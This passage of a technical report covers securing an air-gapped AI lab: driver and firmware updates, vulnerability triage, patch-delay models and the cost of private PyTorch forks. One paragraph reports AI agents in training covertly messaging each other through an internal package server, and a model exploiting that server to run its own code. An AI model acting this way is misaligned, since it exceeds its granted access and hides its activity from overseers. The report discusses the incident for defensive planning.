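| R580 | Long-term | August 2025 | August 2028 |
| R595 | Production | March 2026 | March 2027 |
| R620 | Long-term | November 2026 | November 2029 |

A long-term driver branch suits an isolated cluster best. Quarterly releases would mean about 12 updates in three years, which is far easier to manage than a new vLLM release every two and a half weeks. But the lab may have to change branches sooner to support new chips or a new CUDA version.

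A lab has to bring in a driver together with the software around it, because the driver works only with certain versions of that software. The kernel modules and the user-space driver must come from exactly the same release. In its R535 notes, Nvidia tells customers who change driver branches to install the matching Fabric Manager, the program that sets up the switches between accelerators in a server. One R580 release works only with version 4.3 or later of DCGM, Nvidia's monitoring tool. The lab also needs kernel modules for its exact version of Linux. It can compile the open-source modules and sign them with its own key.

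Some fixes are split between driver and firmware. In certain accelerators, one on-chip processor was sending a usage record to another every 20 milliseconds. Nvidia changed the R580 driver in early 2026 to cut this to once an hour, with a separate firmware fix for the longer term. The driver's workaround turns itself off when it detects the new firmware. A lab that imported only the driver would keep using the workaround, perhaps without anyone knowing.

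Engineers would first install the complete set on a few servers and run the same short training comparison they use for package updates. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of new accelerators to confirm that memory isolation works, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The lab could repeat those tests after every firmware update.

On the example cluster, the update might run on 4 servers for two days, then on 256 for a week, and then on all 4,096. Suppose the new driver makes each server hang about once every 1,000 days. The first stage has less than a 1% chance of revealing the fault, and the second has about an 83% chance. On the full cluster, it would cause about four hangs a day, each of which could stop a training run. The second stage needs to be large because a small trial can catch an installation error but would probably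 miss a rare crash.

The final stage, like other large upgrades, should wait for a break between training runs. If the driver causes trouble, administrators can reinstall the old driver set from the internal mirror. Firmware is harder to reverse because manufacturers sometimes block older versions to stop attackers from reinstalling one with a known flaw. Engineers should check before the update whether they can undo it, and keep some servers on the old firmware until the trial ends.

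### Replacing the vendor's online services

Licensing is the easiest service to replace. Training on whole accelerators with Nvidia's ordinary data-centre driver needs no licence server. Nvidia's vGPU software, which divides an accelerator between virtual machines, needs one, but customers can run the server on their own network and load licence files they download elsewhere.

That local server also needs updates. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software Lifecycle Policy* includes an end-of-life notice for an older licence server, and AhnLab's *NVIDIA (License System) Products February 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) lists Nvidia License System versions up to 3.6 as vulnerable.

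Attestation takes more preparation. Nvidia runs an online service that checks a chip's proof, but also supplies a verifier that customers can run themselves. The verifier compares the proof with reference values for each driver and firmware version. It normally downloads these values and checks with Nvidia that the chip's certificate is still valid. An isolated lab would have to import the reference values with every update, or a healthy accelerator would fail the check.

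The lab would also have to import certificate status records and decide how old a record it will accept. With weekly transfers, it could keep trusting a chip for days after Nvidia had revoked its certificate. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to authenticate one another before they exchange data, so if the lab set the limit too tightly, an expired record could stop a whole training run.

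Telemetry, meaning temperatures, error counts and other readings from the hardware, can stay inside the air-gapped network. NVIDIA's DCGM collects it locally, and the lab can store it in its own database. AMD has a similar tool called the Device Metrics Exporter. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, that let anyone who could reach the tool over the network change GPU settings without logging in. An air gap would have kept outsiders from reaching the tool, but one infected machine inside could have disrupted the AMD GPUs on every server running it.

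### Which vulnerabilities matter behind an air gap

In May 2026 Nvidia fixed 14 driver flaws. The worst, with a severity score of 8.8, could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. MITRE's official record of that flaw, *CVE-2026-24187*, classes the attack as local, which means the attacker must already be able to run something on the machine.

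In the forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for servers at an air-gapped financial site asked Nvidia whether such a flaw needed fixing there. The post lists seven groups of servers with five driver versions. One group used R575, a new feature branch. Endoflife.date shows no R575 release after June 2025, so those servers would have to change branch to get a fix.

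An air-gapped AI lab generally still needs to patch driver vulnerabilities that only local code can exploit. The air gap stops remote attacks, but not attacks from code already inside, such as a malicious package, a disloyal employee's program or an experiment that an AI model wrote. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), from a US consortium for shared research computing, advises administrators to start with shared machines and those that run untrusted work. On an SL5 site, that would put the outer network's experimental servers first. Machines in a weight enclave run only signed code, so they could usually wait until the next restart.

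Flaws that break the separation between virtual machines deserve similar urgency. AMD (2025) disclosed one in August 2025 that could let a malicious virtual machine read and change the memory of its host and of other virtual machines. The SL5 draft allows labs to confine AI-written experiments in virtual machines, and a flaw like this would defeat the confinement. Labs that give each experiment its own physical server would avoid that problem.

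AMD often releases a fix long before it describes the flaw. In February 2026 AMD (2026) disclosed that it had left debugging code active in the video firmware of several Instinct data-centre accelerators, a flaw whose fix had been available since November 2024. In May 2026 AMD (2026) published eight flaws affecting the MI300X, seven of which it had fixed between December 2024 and September 2025. A lab that kept its AMD software current would have installed those seven fixes at least seven months before attackers could read about the flaws. A lab that waited for a bulletin before importing each update would have been exposed for longer.

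AMD plans no fix for the eighth flaw because it is in firmware that the factory locks permanently. The flaw has a severity score of only 1.8, and AMD says the affected firmware holds no GPU data. A serious flaw in the same firmware might force a lab to replace the hardware.

Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) are a bigger worry. A BMC is a small computer inside a server that can reconfigure the server and update its firmware even when the server is off. Malware on a BMC can survive erasing the server's disks. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits.

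Nvidia's eight-GPU boards and newer rack systems have a management controller for the accelerators, separate from the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). In 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned that an attacker with administrator access to the BMC could take over the accelerators' controller on Hopper systems. GCVE (2025) later recorded the same kind of flaw in systems from the next generation, Blackwell (GB200, GB300 and B300). The lab should put management controllers on a separate internal network that only a few administrators' machines can reach.

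Network equipment needs fixes too. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) lists new firmware for ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8, the Nvidia network cards in many AI servers. In August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) covered Nvidia's two switch operating systems, Cumulus Linux and NVOS. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists a Cumulus flaw in the code that handles messages from neighbouring devices. An attacker who controlled one server might therefore take over the switch connected to it and reach other machines.

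Flaws that can only crash a machine are less urgent. AMD's *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference* describes one that AMD fixed for Instinct accelerators in July 2026. A lab could include that fix in its next routine update, unless crashes were already interrupting its runs.

### Reducing the dependence

Under source escrow, a manufacturer deposits its code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the manufacturer closes or ends support. This could let the lab maintain cuBLAS and the user-space driver itself, provided the deposit includes the build scripts and tests and someone has checked that the code compiles. It would do little for firmware, because the lab would also need the signing key. No sensible manufacturer would deposit that key, since every customer's chips accept firmware signed with it.

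A lab could ask the manufacturer to let it read the source code under a confidentiality agreement. Microsoft has offered governments this kind of access to Windows since 2003. The lab's engineers could use the source to look for backdoors and diagnose faults without waiting for outside help. They would also need a reproducible build to confirm that the code they read matches the file the manufacturer ships.

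Contract terms could achieve more if the lab negotiates them early enough. Under control SA-4, Thiergart and colleagues would have purchase contracts specify security features before tapeout, the point when a chip's design is final and goes to the factory. Current chips fall short of what they want. Blackwell's memory isolation, for example, depends on security features of the server's processor, while the draft calls for the accelerator to control it. The contract could also require:

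- a slot in the chip for the lab's own kernel-signing key
- attestation data as files that the lab can import
- signed firmware fixes for as long as the lab expects to use the hardware

Only a very large customer could get a chip maker to change a design, and such an agreement wouldn't change the accelerators the lab already owns. For those, Thiergart and colleagues suggest a partial alternative that doesn't need the manufacturer's cooperation. The lab would run only fused kernels, which combine several operations, after checking that they can't leak data alone or in sequence. This protects secrets but wouldn't help the lab repair a faulty driver.

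Open firmware is a realistic option for the equipment around the accelerators. OpenBMC is an open-source system for management controllers, and SONiC is one for network switches. A lab could choose hardware that supports them and ask the supplier to let it install its own signed builds. No comparable project offers replacement firmware for current Nvidia or AMD accelerators.

Buying from both Nvidia and AMD would protect the lab if one of them withdrew support, and AMD's more open software would let the lab's engineers read and change more of the code. But the lab would have to maintain two training stacks and rewrite its fastest kernels for each. AMD's accelerators also require signed firmware, so the lab would still depend on AMD for firmware. A company that designs its own accelerators, as Google does, can hold the firmware key itself, but it must also write the firmware, the driver and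 the compiler.

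## Measuring how far behind the software falls and keeping it patched

An isolated cluster's software falls behind while each update is screened, approved and tested in a trial installation. In the meantime, researchers go without new features, and known flaws stay open to anyone already inside. Most public evidence about how long this delay lasts comes from auditors of US government networks, who rarely separate delays caused by isolation from those caused by slow administration.

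### What auditors and officials have reported

The Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel that advised the Pentagon, estimated that the military typically took 1 to 18 months to fix a newly found security hole, against the board's target of under a week. It added that processing and approving a change often took the longest. The board gave no data for its typical values, which covered all military software, from travel booking to aircraft controls, so they are better read as informed guesses than as measurements of classified networks.

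The Pentagon inspector general's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018) examined classified networks directly. In March 2018 one site still had serious flaws that had become public in January, and another flaw from 2013, according to DatacenterDynamics' *DoD's missile defense data centers*. An orderly import process might explain a two-month delay in patching, but auditors also found an open flaw dating from 1990, which is too old for that explanation.

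Old systems also weakened other protections. Euronews (2018) reports that two of the five facilities encrypted less than 1% of the sensitive unclassified information on their removable media, and that the security manager at one blamed legacy systems. An undated DoD OIG web entry lists the office's recommendation to fix vulnerabilities promptly as open.

In March 2018 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the department had late patches, unsupported operating systems and 64 systems without a valid authority to operate. Some of the outdated systems held top-secret information, and some had gone years without security updates, according to GigaLaw's *Homeland Security Department Running Outdated Operating Systems*.

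The only official evidence about AI researchers comes from the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. C4ISRNET's *5 concerns the US must tackle to compete in AI* (2019) quotes the commission's finding that slow approvals led researchers in defence laboratories to choose older hardware and software because they could get it sooner. NSCAI (2020) added that these researchers were "cut off" from open-source AI tools and that clearing outside software sometimes took more than a year. The commission didn't say how often this happened, and it was describing defence laboratories in general, not only their classified networks.

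The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, examined the nuclear weapons agency's management more than the age of its software. In September 2022, GAO found that the agency had fully adopted four of six basic security practices on ordinary IT systems, including weapons-design computers (FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*). GAO reported that by May 2023 the agency had not fully carried out any of the nine resulting recommendations.

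Some of this has improved. In June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general (DoW OIG, 2026) reviewed 12 of its own reports on scanning and patching issued since March 2019 and counted 35 of 41 recommendations as closed. But the newest of those reports, from May 2026, found that the Air Force still didn't always fix critical vulnerabilities.

The Pentagon has also set a much faster target for finished AI models. A January 2026 memo calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in its air-gapped Top Secret cloud. It isn't clear that the department meets its target. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy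 AI* (Obis, 2026) reported that when the department announced the May 2026 deals for AI on classified networks, nobody had said when the models would be available there. The target also doesn't cover the open-source libraries that a training run needs.

Networks with an internet connection fall behind too. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests by the research company SemiAnalysis of 32 clusters at 25 companies that rent out GPUs. On one cluster, all the software was more than two years out of date. Only a handful of the companies tracked security notices automatically, and most of the others patched monthly or less often. An isolated lab therefore can't blame all its delays on the air gap.

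### A simple model of the delay

A lab can estimate its own delay by adding four waits. If transfers happen every *I* days, a new release waits *I*/2 days on average for the next one. Screening takes *S* days, approval takes *A* and rollout to the cluster takes *D*. The total delay is

*T* = *I*/2 + *S* + *A* + *D*.

If a release takes *T* days to reach the cluster, the cluster lacks every release from the last *T* days. For a project that publishes every *R* days, that puts it *T*/*R* releases behind on average. Suppose the example cluster needs 5 days for screening, 30 for approval and 7 for rollout. Weekly transfers add an average wait of 3.5 days, so *T* is 3.5 + 5 + 30 + 7 = 45.5 days. The cluster is then 3.25 releases behind a project that publishes every 14 days, about 2.5 feature releases behind vLLM and less than one behind PyTorch.

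The next table changes one step at a time.

| Change | Delay | Releases behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 days | 3.25 |
| Daily transfers instead of weekly | 42.5 days | 3.04 |
| Screening in 1 day instead of 5 | 41.5 days | 2.96 |
| Rollout in 2 days instead of 7 | 40.5 days | 2.89 |
| Approval in 3 days instead of 30 | 18.5 days | 1.32 |

In this example, faster approval saves more time than the other three changes combined. Replacing weekly deliveries with a data diode would save a lab at most three and a half days. If approval took a year, as NSCAI says it sometimes did, the delay would be 380.5 days, or about 27 releases.

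The model also helps to judge suppliers' claims. *The Disconnected Pipeline* (Ober, 2025), a white paper on AI development in secure facilities, describes an unnamed defence laboratory that sent new packages through a diode every hour and was only one hour behind the public internet. Hourly transfers alone would cut the example cluster's delay only to about 42 days. A one-hour lag would leave almost no time for screening, approval or a trial installation.

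A lab that adopts only every *k*th release is, on average, (*k* − 1)/2 releases further behind than one that adopts every release. If a project publishes every two weeks and the lab upgrades every 12 weeks, between training runs, the lab adopts every sixth release. This adds 2.5 releases to its average lag, bringing it to 5.75. Cutting approval to three days would still leave the lab 3.82 releases behind. For software that the lab freezes during a run, fast approval therefore matters mainly for urgent fixes.

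The lab should replace these assumed times with its own records. It could log when each release appeared, when each step finished and when the last server received the release. A few requests can wait for months without changing the average much, so managers should also look at the slowest tenth of requests. Logs will miss researchers who settle for an older tool without asking for a newer one, as the commission found in defence laboratories. A short survey on what people have stopped requesting would help find these cases.

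### Which flaws to patch first

An isolated lab can postpone patches for flaws that an attacker could exploit only through an outside connection. It first has to work out what each attack requires.

| What the attacker needs | Who could have it inside the gap | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| To run a program on the machine | A malicious package, an employee or an AI-written experiment | Emergency on shared machines |
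| To reach a service over the internal network | Any compromised machine inside | Emergency for the mirror, the scheduler and management controllers |
| To get someone to open a harmful file | Whoever made an imported model, dataset or container | Before importing more files of that type |
| To exchange data with the machine over the internet | Nobody, while the gap holds | Routine inside, immediate on the staging machine |

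The standard severity score for a vulnerability has an attack vector field, which distinguishes attacks over a network from those that need access to the machine. Staff can't use this field alone to sort patches, because "network" includes the lab's internal network. They also have to read the description and check whether a compromised machine inside the lab could send the traffic the attack requires.

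A flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, let code in a container image run on the host machine with administrator rights before the container started. The attack needed no outside connection, so an air gap would not have stopped it once the image was imported. Nvidia fixed the flaw in 2025, but Nanos and colleagues could still exploit it at several providers in 2026. Those providers ran each container inside a virtual machine, which limited how far an attacker could get.

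The internal mirror is worth patching early because nearly every machine connects to it. Nanos and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI, apparently the same one that Sonatype described as an agent escaping through a package proxy. From 12 May 2026, AI agents in training used the company's internal package server to leave messages for one another. By late June a newer model had found a flaw that let it run its own code on the server. OpenAI discovered the activity on 4 July, after the agents overloaded the server and it failed. On an air-gapped network, such agents couldn't have reached the internet through the mirror, but they could still have used it to attack other machines inside.

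When no patch is ready, staff can turn off the affected function, block it on machines that don't need it, or remove the package. For example, after the January 2026 flaw in how PyTorch opened weight files, a lab could have stopped importing those files until it had version 2.10.0.

### How many flaws, and how fast attackers use them

Roger Greenwell, chief information officer of the Pentagon's IT agency, said at a defence intelligence conference in August 2026 that vendors were issuing patches "at a rate that we've never seen before", but he gave no figures (Breaking Defense, *Why patching networks against cyberattacks is ‘very scary’*, 2026).

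The counts for AI software are less dramatic. Nanos and colleagues plotted new CVEs per quarter for Nvidia's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, the standard program for running containers. They expected AI tools to have uncovered many more flaws, but as of August 2026 they saw no significant change. The Linux kernel counts were also inconclusive. August was on track to have the most new CVEs of any month since the kernel's developers began assigning their own, but June was close to the long-run median.

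The paper did find a surge in CVEs across all of Nvidia's and AMD's AI software. It says this is probably because developers now change and use these programs more, and suggests that AI tools might also be introducing some of the flaws. It also found a significant increase in CVEs among the organisations in Project Glasswing, compared with similar organisations outside it. Greenwell may therefore be right about the large vendors that supply the Pentagon, even though the five core programs show no such rise.

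CVE counts may also lag behind discoveries, because assigning and publishing an entry takes at least a week and human reviewers have more reports than they can handle. An isolated lab that imported only the CVE catalogue would learn about some flaws late, so it should also import vendors' notices and projects' release notes. Ideally it would do this every day, since text files are small and easier to screen than programs.

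Attackers seem to need less time than they once did to exploit a published flaw, although the evidence is thin. DoW OIG says attackers can target a newly known weakness within hours, when it once took weeks, but cites no measurements. For example, on a badly outdated cluster, Nanos and colleagues built a working attack between two of their own customer accounts in an afternoon with AI help. But the leading closed models refused many of their requests for attack code, and one open-weight model sometimes wrote attacks that didn't work.

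An air gap gives defenders some extra time because an outside attacker must still get the attack code across. That advantage is smaller if capable models run experiments inside, because a model that can read an imported description of a flaw may be able to exploit it before the patch arrives. The lab could send sensitive notices about flaws only to its security staff until the fix is in place.

Early warning of flaws would help more. Nvidia tells selected customers about flaws before publication through an embargo programme, which Nanos and colleagues recommend that GPU cloud companies join. A week's notice could cover most of the time an isolated lab needs for an emergency import. The benefit may shrink if several researchers using AI tools find the same flaw at once. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, argues that flaws found by AI are hardly secret.

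### Waiting for malware or patching quickly

Waiting a week before adopting a release gives others time to discover malware, but it can also leave a known flaw unpatched for another week. For routine updates, the wait adds little or no delay because the lab can review the release at the same time. In the 45.5-day example, a new release already spends 35 days in screening and approval, so a seven-day wait adds nothing. If the lab cut approval to one day, screening and approval would take six days, and the wait would add one more day.

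Urgent fixes are harder. LiteLLM's two malicious releases of 2026 were on PyPI for just over four hours in total. A LiteLLM download at a random moment that year therefore had about a one in 2,000 chance of fetching one, and most packages had no such attack. If a malicious release and an exploited flaw would do equal harm, waiting a week makes sense only if the chance of someone exploiting the flaw that week is below one in 2,000. For a serious flaw on a machine that runs untrusted code, the lab should usually patch at once.

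This calculation fails if an attacker publishes a fake emergency fix to make people hurry. Before importing an urgent release, staff should confirm through a second channel that the flaw is real and that the maintainers issued the fix. They can also import less code by taking only the fix. A new vLLM release can include hundreds of commits, while a security fix may change only a few lines. Engineers can read those lines and apply them to the version already on the cluster, but the lab then has to maintain an altered copy. This isn't possible with a closed driver, so the lab would have to test the vendor's whole release on a few exposed machines first.

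A patch can also fail to fix the flaw. The Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer told the August conference about a vendor whose patch took several weeks to arrive and then didn't work. An isolated lab would have to transfer a replacement across the gap, where a connected one could just download it, so the lab should confirm on a test server outside the gap that a patch closes the flaw before bringing it in.

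Government officials now accept more risk that a patch will disrupt a system. Colin Hankey, a State Department chief information officer, said staff no longer had time to work out exactly what each patch would affect, according to Breaking Defense. At the start of the war in Ukraine, US Strategic Command considered whether to stop patching to keep systems available, but officials decided this was untenable and set up a team to review every planned interruption. These are personal accounts and include no figures for delays or failures.

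A training lab can tolerate interruptions better than a military command centre can. If the example cluster stopped for half an hour every week to install patches, it would lose 26 hours a year, or 0.3% of its time. That is about 850,000 accelerator-hours. The lab could reduce the loss by patching when a job restarts anyway. An untested driver that crashed a few servers every day could waste far more accelerator-hours.

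### The effect on research speed

In a white paper, Ober claims that cutting developers off from online packages typically slows development by 80 to 90%, but gives no data, survey or method to support the figure. Ober also says that getting one library can take three to four weeks in a classified environment, compared with 30 seconds at a start-up. Such a wait is plausible at some sites, but researchers can do other work in the meantime.

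The example cluster's 300 researchers work a combined 1,500 days a week and make 60 package requests. If each request took a full day of forms and workarounds, they would lose 4% of their working time. For an 80% slowdown, each request would have to take up 20 days of actual work. This estimate leaves out the other ways researchers would lose time, which are harder to count.

Many projects don't offer their documentation as a searchable download, so importing it takes extra work. An outside company's coding assistant would be available only if that company agreed to install it on the isolated network. Researchers would also see competitors' new papers and code later, which could matter more than any delay in getting packages.

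Isolation also prevents some failures. With pinned versions, a new release is less likely to break an experiment that worked last month. Installing from the internal mirror can be faster than downloading from the internet, and it keeps working when a public index is down. A connected lab could get the same benefits by running its own mirror, but isolation forces a lab to work this way.

The lab's own models could make up for some of these losses. They can search imported documentation, explain unfamiliar code and write a small missing tool while a request is pending. They could also help maintain modified copies of outside software. The lab can keep the models useful for this work by importing each package with its documentation, source code and list of known bugs.

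No published study seems to have compared the same researchers' output before and after they moved behind an air gap. A lab could collect this evidence before it has to switch. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post for a lab's chief information security officer, proposes recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and then finding a replacement for each. It also suggests trying secure tools early, while staff can still go back to their old ones if the first version is too awkward. For instance, a team could work from the internal mirror alone for a month and record every task it couldn't finish.

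## Maintaining private copies of open-source frameworks

An isolated lab often alters the open-source code it imports, for example to apply one security fix without taking a whole new release. The altered copy is a private fork, which nobody outside the lab will maintain. Forks are common on connected networks too. In a Linux Foundation survey reported in *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution* (Boysel and Lawson, 2026), 45% of organisations kept at least one. Of those, 54% gave custom features as a reason and 37% gave security patches or compliance rules.

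### How a fork drifts

Suppose a lab's engineers copy PyTorch 2.14 and change how it moves data between accelerators. Meanwhile, PyTorch's developers keep changing the same code. When 2.15 comes out, the engineers have to reapply their changes on top of it, which is called rebasing. Git combines the two sets of changes automatically unless both sides have edited the same lines. In that case, it stops and reports a merge conflict, and someone has to decide what the combined code should do.

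Merge conflicts are easy to notice, and so are most compilation failures, which happen when upstream developers have renamed or removed a function that the lab's code calls. A change in behaviour is harder to notice because the lab's code still compiles. In version 2.14, for instance, PyTorch's developers rewrote many of the rules for splitting arrays of numbers across accelerators. They warn that the new rules are stricter, so code that matched an old rule by accident may now need extra data movement. This could slow down a lab's private code even if nobody has edited it.

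In a worse case from Linux, a developer used an automatic rule to convert seven LED drivers to a newer interface. In four of them, the change let the kernel use memory it had already freed. All four compiled, and the fault stayed in the official kernel for more than four years, according to Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Up with the Kernel*.

The lab's own bug fixes make the drift worse. If the lab can't send a fix to PyTorch, someone upstream may later fix the same bug differently, and the two fixes will conflict at the next rebase. If nobody upstream fixes it, the lab has to reapply its fix at every rebase.

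### Four ways to maintain a fork

Freezing the fork is the simplest policy, and it suits a training run in progress, when any change might alter the results. It takes almost no work until a serious flaw appears or the lab buys a new generation of chips. By then the fork may be far behind, since PyTorch now receives about 20,000 commits a year.

A lab can also freeze a framework's features but backport security fixes, which means copying each fix from the new version into the old one. This suits software that must stay stable for a year or more. Companies that sell long-term-support versions of Linux work this way. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, released in 2019, keeps version 4.18 of the kernel for its ten years of support, while Red Hat's engineers copy in fixes from newer kernels.

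Backporting gets harder as the two versions diverge. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux change that relied on a data structure missing from an older kernel. To apply the change to that kernel, a developer had to pass the information through a chain of four functions instead. *BackportBench* (2025) cites earlier findings that backports often come late or not at all, which removes much of their security benefit.

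Rebasing at intervals suits the lab's research software because researchers want new features and new chips need new code. Longer intervals mean fewer but harder rebases.

The last option is to write a small core that does only what the lab's training runs need. A run uses a small part of PyTorch, which has rules for splitting 1,239 operations across accelerators. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's llm.c project trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, without PyTorch, using a few thousand lines of C and CUDA. A frontier run needs much more than that, but a small core might suit the weight enclave, where the lab has to test and sign all the code. The lab would have no upstream changes to merge, but its engineers would have to write new kernels for each generation of chips and translate every new method that arrives as PyTorch code. Huawei has gone further and built a whole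 training stack.

A large lab would probably use several of these policies at once, for example keeping a frozen version for the current run and a regularly rebased one for experiments. It would then have to apply each security fix to every version separately.

### What forks have cost other organisations

Linux has the longest record of what happens to code kept outside an open-source project. Its developers don't keep the kernel's internal interfaces stable. When they change one, they usually update the drivers in the official source code before removing the old version, but anyone with a private driver has to update it themselves. One such change took about 2,000 commits to the official drivers, most of them made by a single developer.

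Yang, Liu and colleagues found that interface changes now require rewriting about 11,400 lines of official Linux driver code in a typical release, compared with about 500 in the early 2000s. Part of the increase is because Linux has about eight times as many driver files as in 2005. Private forks often get some time to adapt. More than half of the function replacements in the study were spread over several releases, and those typically took one and a half to two years.

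Android shows how a company can reduce this work. Phones used to run a version of Linux that Google, the chip maker and the phone maker had each modified in turn. Google estimated that as much as half of the kernel code running on a device could come from outside both official Linux and Google's version. Since Android 12, new phones with a recent kernel have had to use a kernel that Google builds, with the manufacturers' code in separate modules that connect through a stable interface. Google also tries to get new features accepted into official Linux first. An isolated lab could likewise keep its changes in separate modules, but it could not contribute features to the official project.

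The Linux Foundation survey is one of the few sources that give costs in hours. It dates from November 2025 and has 567 usable responses, 238 of which covered the cost of forks (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026, *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*).

| Organisation | Forks | Hours per fork per release | Total hours per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 250 employees | 7 | 21 | 147 |
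| 250 to 4,999 employees | 89 | 56 | 4,984 |
| 5,000 employees or more | 136 | 82 | 11,152 |
| All | 86 | 60 | 5,160 |

Boysel and Lawson estimate the average cost at $258,000 per release cycle, assuming labour at $50 an hour. The estimate relies on respondents' own figures, and the Linux Foundation has an interest in persuading companies to contribute. Projects also release at very different intervals, so the annual cost could be several times higher or lower. If a PyTorch fork took 82 hours per release, the figure for large organisations, it would need about 530 hours a year, or a third of one engineer's time. A fork with deep changes to the training code would probably need more.

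### An estimate for PyTorch

PyTorch (2026) counted 3,117 commits in the 56 days between versions 2.14 and 2.15, or about 20,000 a year. This rate seems fairly steady. PyTorch reported 2,926 commits for version 2.12, and the PyTorch Foundation counted 3,328 for version 2.13.

Most of these commits would not affect the lab's changes. If *N* is the number of upstream commits a year, *a* the share that touch files the lab has altered, and *c* the share of those that conflict, the lab faces *N* × *a* × *c* conflicts a year. If each takes *h* hours, and each of *r* rebases a year needs *F* hours of building and testing, the yearly work is

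*H* = *N* × *a* × *c* × *h* + *r* × *F*.

If 10% of commits touch altered files and 10% of those conflict, there will be 200 conflicts a year. Assuming each takes four hours to resolve, that is 800 hours of work. Monthly rebasing adds 1,440 hours of testing, assuming 120 hours per rebase. The total is 2,240 hours a year, or about 1.3 engineers working 1,700 hours each.

With yearly rebasing, an engineer resolves each conflict after many later changes have built on it, so this estimate assumes 12 hours per conflict. Testing a whole year of changes might take 480 hours, which brings the total to 2,400 + 480 = 2,880 hours, or 1.7 engineers. None of these shares or hours was measured, so the next table varies them.

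| Change in assumptions | Engineers, monthly rebasing | Engineers, yearly rebasing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2% of commits touch altered files | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 30% touch altered files and 20% of those conflict | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Each conflict takes twice as long | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Testing takes twice as long | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| A conflict takes 8 hours after a year, not 12 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

A lab with few changes could save work by rebasing once a year, though this would leave its researchers about six months behind upstream on average. A lab with many changes should rebase often. The amount of work depends most on the number of altered files, so the easiest way to limit it is to make fewer changes or keep them in separate files.

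The lab would also maintain forks of other frameworks, such as vLLM, which recently received about as many commits a day as PyTorch. Rebasing five forks like the one in the first row every month would take between six and seven engineers. If all five had the heavy changes in the third row, it would take about 18. A lab with the example cluster's 300 researchers could pay for either team, but few people understand the internals of PyTorch and its kernels, as these engineers would need to.

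### What secrecy adds

Companies with private forks can often reduce their maintenance work by contributing their changes upstream. Once a project accepts a change, whoever later redesigns the surrounding code will normally update that change too. An isolated lab can't share changes that reveal its methods, so it has to update those changes itself.

In PyTorch 2.15, for example, the developers switched the default to a rewritten version of the code that connects PyTorch to NCCL, one release after introducing it as an option. A lab that had modified the old code could keep using it for now through a setting that restores it. If the developers later remove the old code, the lab would have to redo its changes for the new design or maintain all of the old code itself.

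A lab's contributions to an open-source framework can reveal details of its work even when they contain no model code. A fix for a fault that appears only when 100,000 accelerators communicate suggests how large the lab's cluster is, and a fast kernel for an unusual number format suggests how the lab trains its models. Bug reports can leak the same kinds of information. If a lab's engineers had contributed to PyTorch for years and suddenly stopped, outsiders might also guess that the work had moved behind an air gap.

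Contributors who responded to the Linux Foundation survey also got at least two months' notice of important changes, on average. An isolated lab could get some of this benefit by importing PyTorch's public design discussions along with the code. Staff outside the gap could also contribute fixes for bugs that any user might hit, after a colleague had checked that the fixes revealed nothing confidential.

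The lab can avoid some forks by using the extension points that a project offers. Adding a new communication system to PyTorch used to require changing PyTorch itself. Since version 2.14, the new system can be a separate package that PyTorch loads when it starts. The package could still break when PyTorch changes the interface, but it wouldn't cause merge conflicts. If the lab needs an extension point that doesn't exist, it could propose a general one to the project and keep its own use secret.

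### How much AI agents could do

AI agents could take over much of this work, and a frontier lab would have capable ones inside the air gap. They do best at backporting because the original patch already contains the correct fix, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on kernel bugs. When models had to devise their own fixes for 80 difficult kernel crashes, they repaired at most 6%.

Published success rates for backporting depend heavily on how researchers count success. The same review reports that FixMorph, an older tool that doesn't use a language model, correctly backported 75% of 350 patches. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested five tools under common rules, FixMorph's success rate was 28.1%.

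An agent called PortGPT did best of the five on the newer cases. It succeeded on 85.2% of patches that needed no changes for the older version but only 24.0% of those that needed restructuring, and it failed on every patch of more than 500 lines. Each patch took an average of 2.2 minutes and cost $0.38. PortGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models should do considerably better.

Agents seem to have more trouble when there is no sign that the code needs changing. Yang, Liu and colleagues gave models 316 tasks that each involved updating a Linux driver for a newer kernel. DeepSeek Flash matched the developers' change in 41.0% of cases where the old driver no longer compiled, but in only 3.3% of cases where it still did. Pointing out the outdated code raised the second figure to 10.4%. Some of the answers that didn't match were acceptable alternatives, while others were faulty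 or incomplete. DeepSeek Flash is not among the strongest models, but the gap suggests that a lab shouldn't treat successful compilation as proof that a rebase is finished.

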